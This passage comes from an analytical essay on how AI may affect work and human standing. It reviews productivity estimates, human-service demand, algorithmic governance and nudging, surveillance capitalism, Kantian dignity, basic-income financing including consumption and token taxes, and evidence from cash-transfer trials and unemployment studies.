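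Acemoglu then lowered the draft estimate to below 0.55 per cent because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while other tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports his forecast that GDP will rise by 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over the decade.

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, the result is very sensitive to them. If AI affected half of all tasks, half of those were worth automating and the average saving was 30 per cent, the gain would be 7.5 per cent, more than ten times the draft figure. These numbers are only an illustration, but AI has improved a great deal since 2023, when researchers produced the 20 per cent estimate. In an experiment in the summer of 2026, reported in *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), participants used an AI agent that rewrote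 computer games in response to ordinary messages. The experiment also casts doubt on Acemoglu's further reduction, because making a game fun is a task with no objective measure of success, yet buyers valued games designed by AI alone more highly than games people designed with its help.

The average saving is harder to judge, because an algorithm may be able to do a task without saving an employer money. A 2024 study of 11 occupations in Denmark found that chatbot users saved only about 2.8 per cent of their working hours, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025). That supports Acemoglu's caution, although those workers used older chatbots that could do much less on their own.

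On balance, Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks affected now looks too low, but a small saving in the first few years is still plausible. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects more broadly that his calculation leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy. Savings on existing tasks don't include the value of things nobody makes yet. Autor and Thompson repeat Brynjolfsson's observation that if the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would still have had no penicillin, telecommunications or flight.

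Even if the estimate is right, it is only partly reassuring for workers. Employers could automate many tasks for a tiny saving on each, which would displace many people but barely change productivity.

### Slow institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect gradual change for a different reason. They argue in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's large economic and social effects will arrive "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products, and spreading those products through society. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model, a legal research tool that uses it, and the much slower process of persuading law firms to adopt the tool.

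Each stage has its own delays. A model might pass a bar exam while the tool built on it still invents cases, and a good tool might sit unused until a firm changes how it checks work and bills clients. Narayanan says in slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology* that evaluating a model doesn't show whether products based on it are useful.

In their September 2025 guide on Normal Tech, the site where they write, they warn readers not to adopt this view only because one new model disappoints them. They noticed a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI released GPT-5 and thought it strange that a single product changed so many minds. By the same reasoning, an impressive release wouldn't refute their view. The important test of it is how quickly organisations change the way they work.

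So far the evidence is mixed. The share of American workers who use AI on the job doubled to 40 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and Conlon and Schwardmann note that workers adopted it faster than the personal computer or the internet. But a lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy an email counts as a user, even if her firm works as it did before. The small time savings in Denmark are consistent with this kind of use, where workers adopt AI but firms don't change how they work.

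Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that hospitals, courts and large companies will change more slowly than software does. That delays displacement and gives people time to retrain and governments time to respond, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to keep paying for human work once those institutions have changed.

### Whether buyers will pay for a human

A preference for human service could protect some work for longer, because a machine can't satisfy a customer who wants a person. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas builds a theory of future employment on this idea. In 1900 about 40 per cent of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2 per cent do. Food became cheaper, but people can eat only so much, so they spent their extra income on other things. Imas expects the same to happen with most manufactured goods and routine services as AI makes them cheaper.

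He thinks much of the money would go to what he calls the relational sector, where part of a service's value comes from the person providing it. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and live performance, and says that relational fields already employ nearly 50 million Americans. He also cites Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided that it had gone too far and began hiring more baristas per shop. One company's change of strategy proves little, but it suggests that businesses may still want people for work that is easy to automate.

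People say they prefer human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), a survey about creative work, 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for something a human had made. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people gave the same paintings lower ratings when they believed a machine had made them.

How people spend their own money is less encouraging. For *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 participants a short story, telling some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Those who thought it was AI-written rated it lower, but they were willing to pay just as much to finish it and spent as long reading it. Almost 40 per cent later said they would have paid less for an AI's story, which Abel and Johnson take as a sign that many people don't realise how far their opinions differ from their choices.

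Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is a harder test, because the human designers competed directly with AI. Across three studies with 1,025 people, some participants improved simple computer games by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For the competing games, a language model sent the same agent one set of instructions without human help. Other participants then said how much they would pay to play each game for at least a minute, knowing that they might have to pay.

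In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human designers' games. Games by 180 creative professionals, including designers and game developers, also fetched less than the AI's, though the professionals had expected to beat the AI by 17 cents. Telling buyers who had designed each game made no clear difference. The AI's games were worth 6.8 cents more when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents more when they did.

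These results are strong evidence against the hope that a "human-made" label will protect ordinary creative work. They are much weaker evidence about nursing or teaching. The buyers never met the designers, the games lasted about a minute, and both kinds of game relied on AI to write the code. A patient who wants a nurse at the bedside is paying for someone's presence, which none of these experiments offered.

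A human maker may also add more value when the product is unique. Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints. People bid 44 per cent more for a human-made print when it was the only copy, but only 21 per cent more for an AI-made one. Imas suggests that people see anything AI makes as easy to reproduce, even if only one copy exists. This effect could help painters and tailors more than people who write advertisements.

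### Whether the preference would be enough

Philip Trammell, an economist who has debated these questions with Imas, doubts that a taste for human service will keep up with economic growth. In a comment on Imas's essay, he says that since the Dark Ages the rich seem to have spent more than the poor on artisanal goods, which people value partly for their human maker. People are now hundreds of times richer, but they spend almost none of their income on live performers, presumably because inventors keep creating other things to buy. Performers are a small part of the relational sector, so this doesn't settle the question for care or education. But it does show that what billionaires buy today, which Imas uses as evidence, may be a poor guide to what everyone will buy in a much richer economy.

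In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the growth of compute, the computing capacity on which AI systems run. He models an economy where AI can do all economically valuable work, and finds that people may still keep some work that growth doesn't depend on. Fortune (2026) reports his explanation that much of today's work may not be important enough to automate. Care and live performance could well survive this way. But as compute keeps expanding in his model, labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Imas accepts that the share may fall but expects it to remain substantial, so he and Restrepo disagree mainly about whether spending on human service can grow nearly as fast as everything else.

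Even a strong preference for human workers won't keep their work valuable if nobody can pay for it. Drago and Laine made this objection about human teachers, saying that parents might want them but there might be nobody to fund them. Autor and Thompson raise the same problem for a world where human labour is no longer scarce. Workers now receive about 60 per cent of the value that industrial economies produce, and if that income disappeared, most people would have nothing else to sell.

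Imas's theory works best if ordinary people share the gains from automation, since they would then have money to spend on one another's services. If the gains went mostly to a few owners, the relational sector might mostly serve those owners. People without capital could still teach and nurse one another, but they would need money from somewhere else for food, rent and electricity.

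## The case that people stay needed but lose control

People could keep their jobs, wages and votes and still spend their lives following decisions they can neither understand nor contest. On this view, subordination is the near-term danger because it can happen before machines are able to do all human work. It only requires software that schedules shifts, ranks search results or picks taxpayers to audit, without the people affected having an effective say in how it does so.

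### Decisions that nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of governance in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part. This can happen without an AI seizing power. A tax office would fit the description if software chose whom to audit and officials simply carried out its recommendations.

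Danaher sets aside the familiar worry about secret data collection. He concentrates on opacity, meaning that people cannot follow a system's reasoning even if nobody hides it. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Public decisions are legitimate, so that a government may rightly enforce them, only if people can take part in the procedure and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems reduces both participation and understanding.
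3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He adapts it from David Estlund's argument about rule by experts. If good results were all that made a government legitimate, the people who best knew how to achieve them should rule. Estlund rejects rule by experts because they may be unable to justify their decisions in terms that other people can accept. With algorithms, even the designers may be unable to explain the decisions.

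One objection to the first premise is that people have never understood most public decisions. Few taxpayers could explain the tax code, and courts rely on expert witnesses. Danaher replies that this is a compromise people put up with, and that algorithms could make it worse. He thinks citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors a system uses, not just know its general aim, though he doesn't expect them to read computer code.

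That seems a fair demand on behalf of someone facing an audit. It is less clear why every citizen must understand the audit program if an independent court can examine it and overturn its decisions. Being able to contest a decision may matter more than understanding it, although a person who doesn't know why the software picked her will struggle to contest the decision.

The premise also fits awkwardly with Danaher's view that legitimacy depends on both results and procedures. Suppose an audit program with rules that any accountant could check finds 80 of every 100 tax evaders, and an opaque program finds 90. If understanding is strictly necessary for legitimacy, finding ten more evaders can never justify the opaque program, but it might if understanding is one value among several. Danaher discusses the choice as a trade-off, which suggests the second reading. On that reading, his argument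 shows that opacity counts against a program, but not that it always outweighs better results.

The opaque program might even be fairer. Danaher cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious prejudice. Danaher doesn't endorse the argument, since programmers can build the same prejudice into software, but he thinks careful design could reduce that prejudice.

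One reply to the second premise is that governments could require software that people can understand. Danaher sees three obstacles. First, companies protect their programs as trade secrets, and agencies fear that people will learn to cheat the programs they use. Second, programs that learn from data form their own rules, which even specialists find hard to interpret. Third, new programs run on top of older ones, so understanding one program explains little about the whole system.

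Governments could remove the first obstacle by changing the law. The other two are harder to remove, but they matter only where an opaque system works much better than an understandable one. If the simple audit program found 89 evaders instead of 80, a government would have little reason to buy the opaque one. Human officials can be opaque too. An auditor may not know that he is harder on foreign names, but a court could check an algorithm for the same bias by running it on thousands of test cases. The second premise is therefore true of some systems but not others.

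The usual remedy is to require a human to review each decision. Danaher objects that reviewers who can't understand the system have no basis for overruling it, and that those who can understand it belong to a new elite of experts whom everyone else must trust. The second point is weaker, because judges and auditors are already such elites and the public can hold them to account.

### Steering people who still choose

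In Danaher's examples, an institution decides about someone. In *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), the legal scholar Karen Yeung considers software that leaves the decision to the user but arranges the options. She starts from the nudge, a term that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised for a design that predictably changes behaviour without banning any option or significantly changing its cost. For example, a cafeteria nudges its customers by putting fruit in front of the chocolate cake.

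Yeung's "hypernudge" is personal and keeps changing, unlike a cafeteria, which nudges everyone in the same way. She compares a speed hump, which slows ambulances as well as reckless drivers, with Google Maps, which calculates a new route whenever a driver ignores its advice. A hypernudge adjusts to what the user does and to patterns across the whole population, and it sends data back to the designer for other uses. It can also operate on a much larger scale, since a change to Facebook's news feed can affect millions of people at once, while a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time.

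She thinks consent is a poor safeguard. She cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies a person encounters online would take 244 hours a year. A clear warning might help, but it could also stop the nudge from working. If the cafeteria put up a sign explaining why the fruit was at the front, customers might stop responding to the placement. She also imagines Facebook announcing that its feed favours certain election candidates. Users who objected could leave, but most would never read the announcement.

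Yeung doesn't establish how strongly hypernudges influence people. She mentions critics who doubt that nudges work, then sets their doubts aside to concentrate on manipulation. A weak nudge doesn't become strong just because software updates it every second, so her claim that hypernudges are extremely powerful needs separate evidence.

Google Maps is also an odd example of lost control, because the driver picks the destination and constant updating helps her reach it. Yeung's concept of a hypernudge covers both this and a feed that secretly favours a candidate, so not every hypernudge takes away someone's authority. That depends on whether the designer wants what the user wants.

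Her deeper reply is that technology shapes how people see themselves and what they want, so we can't treat their preferences as independent of it. This is plausible, but it is also true of families, schools and newspapers. Something else must explain why software is worse, possibly the way its owners make money.

### Profit from predicting behaviour

According to Shoshana Zuboff's *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Google at first used records of people's searches only to improve its search engine, but began using them to match advertisements to users when investors wanted revenue after the dot-com crash. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Zuboff uses the term "behavioural surplus" for the data a company collects beyond what it needs to run its service. Companies use this data to predict what people will do and sell those predictions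 to other businesses.

Competition then pushes companies to collect more data, and more kinds of it, from the home, the car and the body. Eventually they find that they can predict behaviour most reliably by shaping it. Zuboff's examples include the game Pokémon Go, which led players to shops and restaurants that had paid for visitors, and systems that can shut off a car's engine when an insurance payment is late.

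Zuboff also describes an unusual kind of indispensability. Companies such as Google need people as a source of data, but their paying customers are advertisers. She contrasts this with older firms, which relied on the public as workers and buyers and so had a reason to keep wages up. Being needed for data gives people little leverage, because a company loses almost nothing when a single user leaves. This resembles Harari's second threat, in which people remain valuable collectively but not individually.

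In *The Surveillance Business*, the critic Rob Lucas doubts the economics. He points out that recording someone's behaviour doesn't take it away from them, and that the same record can both improve a search engine and sell an advertisement, so it is hard to say which part is surplus. Advertising is also a cost to the companies that buy it, which limits how far it can dominate the economy.

Lucas argues that perfect prediction would also be self-defeating. Suppose a shopper has $100 left to spend this month. A company that guarantees that $100 to a shoe shop can't also sell it to a hotel. It earns more from predictions that are just good enough to keep both businesses bidding for her attention. In *Capitalism's New Clothes*, Evgeny Morozov argues that Zuboff never explains how the digital economy as a whole produces value, so readers can't judge whether surveillance capitalism is its worst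 form.

These objections seriously weaken the claim that companies are moving towards total control, but a business can profit from changing the behaviour of only a small share of its customers. Zuboff quotes the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, who was pleased to change what even 5 per cent of people did.

Lucas worries more about states that track protesters and rankings that quietly reinforce inequality than about shopping, because a consumer can walk away from an advertisement. This distinction is useful, but walking away is not always easy. Zuboff, for example, describes a home thermostat whose owner loses security updates if she refuses the company's terms.

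### Harari's argument from prediction

Harari's driver, who learns to trust her navigation app over her instinct, illustrates his broader argument. He thinks people used to have good reason to follow their feelings, because nobody else could see inside them. In a talk at Google (2018), he said that corporations now have this privileged access. ArtsJournal's *In the church of big data* (2016) quotes his explanation that biologists are working out how feelings arise while computers can process far more data than before.

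The argument also assumes that if a system predicts a person's choices better than she can, it is rational for her to follow its advice. It then assumes that if the advice keeps working, she will follow it more often, until she no longer makes the decisions herself.

The first of these steps is mistaken because predicting a person's choice is different from knowing what is good for them. A system might predict with 95 per cent accuracy that a smoker trying to quit will buy cigarettes tonight, but that gives him no reason to buy them. In ServiceSpace's *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself*, a conversation with Harari, the technology critic Tristan Harris describes opening one YouTube video after lunch, although he knows he has ended up watching two or three in the past. A system could correctly predict that he will watch three and still be wrong about how he wants to spend his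 afternoon. If it also chooses the next video, it helps make its prediction come true, so its accuracy doesn't show that it understands him.

Harari could answer that a better system would predict how satisfied people will be with their choices later. Its advice would be more useful, but someone would still have to decide whether to measure satisfaction next week or in ten years, and how to weigh a career against time with children. A person who sets those aims keeps an important part of her authority even if software works out how to reach them. Major decisions are also hard to learn from because nobody sees how a different marriage, for example, would have turned out, so neither she nor the system can check the advice properly.

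Repeatedly deferring to an algorithm doesn't necessarily end a person's authority either. A driver who follows an app every day can still ignore it tomorrow, unless she has forgotten how to find her way. The threat to her authority is more serious when a bank or an employer defers to an algorithm's judgement of her, because her own view of that judgement then makes no difference.

### Who decides how employers use the technology

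Acemoglu and his MIT colleague Simon Johnson argue in their 2023 book *Power and Progress* that owners and managers have real choices about which systems to build. As the economist Joshua Gans summarises their position in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, prices and regulations influence the direction of technology, but powerful people have considerable discretion over whether it saves labour or makes workers more productive. Acemoglu and Johnson also think different choices followed where labour had more power.

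At work, one of these choices is between equipping people and monitoring them. An employer could buy software that gives an electrician a building's fault history and leaves the repair to her judgement, or software that times each job and penalises her for taking longer than average. She keeps her job either way, but the second option is a form of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay, discipline or dismiss workers.

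One of the book's authors, writing for IFOW, a British institute that studies work, gives three reasons why companies tend to choose badly. They focus too much on cutting costs, unions are too weak to resist, and Britain and the United States typically tax labour four or five times as heavily as spending on software and equipment. The tax difference helps explain automation but not monitoring, since an employer who monitors workers still pays them.

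Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker AI*, call the better path pro-worker technology, which they define as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, complains that the paper leaves him unsure what the term means. He has a point, because workers' interests can conflict, as when an AI assistant helps beginners at the expense of veterans. The definition also doesn't guarantee workers any authority, since a technology could make someone's skills more valuable while recording every minute of her day.

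How much discretion owners have is also disputed. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put firms that keep people in control at a disadvantage. If monitoring raises profits, a considerate employer may have to copy a harsher rival. Acemoglu and Johnson's claim is most convincing where both designs are about equally profitable, or where laws and unions stop rivals from gaining an advantage from the harsher one.

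### When handing over a decision makes people freer

People have always let others decide things for them, and have often gained freedom by doing so. A patient who trusts a doctor may live longer and do more of what she cares about. A driver with a map can visit towns she could not have found alone. On this opposing view, algorithms extend this old and sensible habit. Danaher himself accepts that apps can help people improve their health and keep to their own goals.

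Danaher considers whether personal AI assistants could help people understand the other systems that affect them. Some philosophers hold that tools such as notebooks can form part of a person's mind, in which case an assistant's understanding might count as partly the user's own. Danaher replies that using a calculator doesn't give anyone conscious understanding of the calculation. That is true, but hardly anyone feels ruled by a calculator, so a lack of understanding can't be enough to make delegating a task a loss of control.

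Four conditions seem to separate the two:

| Condition | Delegation | Surrender |
|---|---|---|
| Revocability | A driver turns off the app and takes another road | A courier who ignores the app gets no more work |
| Understanding | A doctor explains the main risks of an operation | A bank can't say why it refused a loan |
| Alternatives | A patient gets a second opinion | Every lender relies on the same score |
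| Whose interests the system serves | A doctor has a duty to put the patient first | A feed keeps people watching to please advertisers |

A system doesn't have to meet all four fully. Most patients understand little about their treatment, but they can refuse it or see someone else, and the law punishes doctors who betray them. A free map app may partly serve advertisers and still leave drivers in charge, because they can easily ignore it.

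These protections can also weaken without anyone removing them. Drivers may lose their sense of direction, and rival apps may close or start buying their routes from the same supplier. The right to refuse a system then becomes less useful, even though it still exists.

People dealing with governments usually lack two of the conditions. A taxpayer can't turn off the audit program or switch to another tax office, so she depends much more on knowing the reasons for a decision and being able to appeal to someone who can overturn it.

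## The case that people can lose their economic role and keep their standing

Pensioners keep their votes and legal rights without a job. According to the fourth view, everyone could live on similar terms after machines take over most work. This view combines a moral claim, that people never mattered because of their usefulness, with a practical claim, that society can provide income and respect without jobs. The moral claim could be true even if the practical one is false.

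### Price and dignity

In 1785 the philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, whereas a person has dignity and therefore has no equivalent. Philosophy Now's *Kant's Theory of Human Dignity* explains that Kant based this status on free will, people's ability to choose their own aims.

Kant rejected Thomas Hobbes's view of human worth, which sounds much like the definition of economic worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that a man's worth is his price, "so much as would be given for the use of his power". If Hobbes is right, a lorry driver is worth less once a driverless lorry can do her job. Kant agreed that people have a price in this sense, but thought they also have a worth that doesn't depend on anyone's need for them. His view is therefore compatible with even the most pessimistic forecast about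 wages.

It is less clear that dignity entitles anyone to an income. Kant thought the duties of respect were negative, such as not treating people merely as tools and not showing them contempt. A government could fulfil those duties without paying anyone. Many later philosophers add positive duties, such as helping people pursue their own aims, and the case for supporting people who have no work depends on duties of this kind.

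Kant's argument also ties dignity to reason and moral choice, which may exclude some people with severe mental disabilities and could in principle include machines. But dignity in his sense doesn't come in degrees, so a machine that reasoned better than any human might have dignity too without reducing anyone else's.

### Deserving regard and receiving it

People who deserve respect may not get it. The philosopher Stephen Darwall separates recognition respect, which means taking proper account of someone's standing when deciding how to act, from appraisal respect, which means thinking well of someone's character or conduct. A benefits office shows recognition respect if it explains its decision to a claimant and lets her appeal, even if its staff privately think she is lazy. Laws can require fair treatment even though they can't make her neighbours admire her.

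Even the belief that everyone has equal worth may be fairly recent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, the word "dignity" mostly meant high rank in English until about 1830 to 1850. Its modern meaning may have first appeared in constitutions in Mexico in 1917 and Germany in 1919. Harari could argue that people came to believe in equal worth in this period because states had begun to need the masses.

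The timing is suggestive but weak evidence. Samuel Pufendorf, a German legal philosopher, wrote in 1672 that people usually answered an insult by saying they were men and not dogs, so the idea of equal standing is older than mass industry. Slavery also shows that usefulness doesn't guarantee respect, since plantation owners depended completely on enslaved people and denied them almost every right.

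### Why the end of work might be good

In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, including many who enjoy their jobs, and that we should hasten its end. Vector's review of the book, also titled *Automation and Utopia*, notes that he defines work unusually, as only what people do for pay or in the hope of pay. Under this definition, raising your own children or growing vegetables for yourself is not work, so a world without work could still be full of effort.

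Danaher lists five threats that automation poses to life outside work: it can block human achievement, make the world harder to understand, capture people's attention, manipulate them, and turn them into passive recipients of benefits. He considers two responses. In a "cyborg utopia", people would merge with technology to stay relevant, which he thinks is risky and possibly impractical. He prefers a "virtual utopia", where people pursue goals in worlds that technology creates and sustains.

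He considers much of ordinary life already virtual, so this is less strange than it sounds. Computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades. People still study the game, compete and take pride in winning, and their achievement never depended on anyone needing their moves.

Danaher's chapter *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* takes the idea further and suggests we can learn from the hikikomori, Japanese people who withdraw from society and rarely leave home. He acknowledges that many see their withdrawal as a serious mental health condition, but proposes that withdrawing from the demands of economic life could be a way to flourish.

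Danaher's argument is persuasive about achievement but weaker about power. Someone who spends her days mastering a game may live well, but she has little influence over the people who run the machines she depends on. His fifth threat, that people become passive, seems to apply to his own preferred future unless people also keep a role in politics. *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work* (2017) discusses what people would do all day but sets aside the separate question of who would get the gains from automation.

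### What a basic income would cost

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. It would give people money to live on and spare them intrusive checks, because nobody would have to prove they need it.

The main difficulty is the cost. Paying each of the roughly 267 million adults in the United States $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. That is about 61 per cent of the roughly $5.2 trillion the federal government collected in the 2025 fiscal year, when it was already spending more than it collected. Yet $12,000 a year is less than the official poverty line for someone living alone.

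The net cost would be lower because many people would pay the money back in higher taxes. The government could also cut other benefits, but the average retired worker already gets about $2,000 a month from Social Security, the state pension, and would lose a lot of income if the new payment replaced it.

A bigger problem is where the money would come from if wages fell. More than four-fifths of federal revenue comes from personal income and payroll taxes, which mostly depend on wages.

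### Taxing spending, then machines

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out how a government could replace that revenue. They give a formula for the most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of everything the economy produces:

*maximum revenue = labour share ÷ (1 + e × labour share)*

Here *e* measures how much people cut back on taxed work when the tax rises. If *e* is 0.5, the maximum across all tax rates is 46 per cent of output when the labour share is 60 per cent, but only 9.5 per cent when the labour share is 10 per cent.

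They therefore recommend shifting to taxes on consumption while people are still the consumers. A constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. At a rate of 25 per cent, $100 buys goods that cost $80 before tax, so the tax takes a fifth of all spending, including spending by owners who have never worked.

A tax like this looks less harsh on poor people if it funds an equal payment to everyone. The table shows the 25 per cent tax combined with a yearly payment of $12,000.

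| Yearly spending, including tax | Tax paid | Payment received | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $2,400 | $12,000 | +$9,600 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $600,000 | $120,000 | $12,000 | −$108,000 |

Household consumption in the United States is about $21 trillion a year. If that total stayed the same and nothing were exempt, the tax would raise about $4 trillion, enough for the payment. In practice governments exempt a lot, often including rent and health care, so the rate would have to be higher.

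The consumption tax fails if owners reinvest most of their profits instead of spending them. Korinek and Lockwood imagine a later stage where AI systems, or a few people who have all they want, control nearly all capital and use it to build more. The government would then have to tax the capital itself. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent. Other plausible assumptions give about 11 per cent, so the figure is only a rough guide.

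They advise against relying on such a tax earlier because it would discourage useful investment. They make an exception for rents, which are profits above what was needed to attract the investment, such as a monopoly's excess profits. If a government can identify rents, it can tax them heavily without discouraging investment.

Korinek and Lockwood disclose that Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic, an AI company, which had no input into the analysis. Their model assumes a government that wants to maximise people's welfare, but doesn't explain why a government would want this if it no longer needed its people.

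### Giving people shares

Governments could also give people a stake in the companies that profit from AI. The state could own the shares through a sovereign wealth fund and pay out the returns, or individuals could own the shares themselves, which Korinek and Lockwood call Universal Basic Capital. Companies could also sign windfall clauses, voluntary promises to share exceptional profits.

Shares in AI companies work like insurance against losing wages. They should pay a lot if AI takes over most work, and if AI disappoints, they pay little but people still have their wages. A country without its own AI companies could buy shares in foreign ones, but it would need to buy them before everyone expected large profits and the price rose.

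The size of the fund is a serious obstacle. At a return of 4 per cent a year, paying every American adult $1,000 a month would take a fund of about $80 trillion, more than two and a half times what the country produces in a year. A fund could start small and grow, but it would not help much if wages fell quickly. If people own shares personally instead, someone in debt may sell them and have nothing left a few years later. Personal ownership does protect the shares from politicians, who can raid a public fund.

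Neither arrangement stops a few people from owning far more than everyone else. For this reason, the economist Kaushik Basu, writing in Mint in 2026, doubts that a basic income would be enough. He suggests a "universal basic share", which despite its name is a limit on how much of the world's wealth any person or small group can hold. He doesn't say who would enforce it across borders.

### Taxing the use of AI

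*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and that companies bill for. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company would owe the government 10 cents on each $1 it charged for tokens. The cloud companies whose computers run the models would check the token counts. If they couldn't verify a count, they would charge a standard amount for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's inner workings.

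The tax would go to the country where the customer lives, not where the AI company is based, so it could raise money in countries like Bangladesh. Harari feared that displaced workers there would get nothing from American technology companies. The tax wouldn't raise much there if people spent little on AI.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that reliable outside checks and standard rates don't exist yet. A company could avoid the tax by running a freely available model on its own computers. AI providers might pass the cost on to customers, and the United States or China could threaten countries that adopted the tax, as the United States did when European countries taxed digital services.

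A more basic problem with the proposal is that it would tax only final consumers, as Korinek and Lockwood advise, even though Irwin and colleagues want to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. An insurance company that replaced its claims staff with AI would be a business user and would pay none of the tax. Taxing business use would fix this, but it would also make hospitals and small firms pay more for tools that help their workers. To fund the American payment, a 10 per cent tax would also need about $32 trillion of taxable AI sales, which is more than the US economy produces in a year.

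*Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), from the Washington think-tank ITIF, argues that taxing AI use would slow the growth that makes countries competitive. It adds that labour's share of income would have to fall from 57 to 52 per cent in a single year before tax revenue dropped. That is a good reason not to rush, but it doesn't answer Korinek and Lockwood, who are concerned with a future where the share falls much further.

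### Money without work

Alaska has paid its residents an annual oil dividend since 1982. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of similar states. They found that the dividend had no effect on overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that residents spent the money locally and so created jobs for others, which would be less likely if machines did most of the work. The dividend, which was $1,606 in 2019, is also too small to show what happens when people can live without a job.

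More than 150 guaranteed-income programmes have run in the United States since 2018, according to The 19th (2024). One of the largest trials came from OpenResearch, a non-profit laboratory founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The University of Toronto reports that OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments through OpenResearch.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial of 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. Their household income averaged about $29,900 in 2019. In the trial, 1,000 people chosen at random received $1,000 a month for three years, while the other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. The payments ran from November 2020 to October 2023, according to the University of Chicago Urban Labs.

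The larger payments had these effects, compared with the smaller ones:

- The share of people in the labour market was 4.1 percentage points lower.
- Recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount.
- Recipients' own income, not counting the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower.
- Most of the time they gained went to leisure, with no detectable increase in childcare, exercise or self-improvement.
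- Jobs didn't get better, and recipients were not clearly more likely to start businesses.
- Wellbeing improved in the first year, then returned to the level of the comparison group.

The Hill adds that physical health was largely unchanged and that stress returned after the first year.

The drop in work that worries critics of basic income would matter much less if machines could do the work instead. The wellbeing result is more discouraging for the fourth view. An extra 40 per cent of household income made people feel better for only about a year, although it let them spend more and work a little less. But the recipients had low incomes, knew the payments would end, and mostly needed a job throughout, so the trial can't show how people would live on a permanent income in a society with few jobs.

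### What people lose when they lose a job

*Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, is the classic study of life without work. It describes an Austrian village where most families came to live on unemployment relief after the textile factory closed around 1930. People had far more free time but did less with it. Loans from the village library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though it stopped charging borrowers. The researchers also timed people on the main street and found that men walked more slowly than women and stopped more often. Many men struggled to say how they had spent the day, while women still had homes to run.

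Money mattered too. The families who coped best had about 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent, compared with 19 for the most apathetic. The evidence from the village therefore doesn't show how much of the harm came from poverty. Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides pay: structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity.

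Later studies confirm that unemployment hurts, and that lost income explains only part of the harm. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined hundreds of studies in *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (2009) and found psychological problems in 34 per cent of unemployed people and 16 per cent of employed people. In studies that followed the same people over time, mental health worsened when they lost a job and improved when they found one, so job loss among people who already had psychological problems doesn't explain the whole gap. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed German men and found that unemployment lowered their life satisfaction by much more than the lost income could explain.

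Retirees, like the unemployed, lack a job and a working routine, but they usually don't suffer in the same way. However, the two groups differ in many other ways, since retirees have pensions and often chose when to stop working. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb made a closer comparison in *Changing Identity* (2014) by studying Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. These people's daily lives and incomes changed little, but their satisfaction with life rose markedly, most likely because they were no longer falling short of the expectation that people of working age should work.

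This is strong evidence that status matters, and it gives the fourth view some support. If hardly anyone had a job, not having one might carry little shame. Andrew Clark's *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) also supports this idea, since it found that unemployed British men were less unhappy in places where more people were unemployed.

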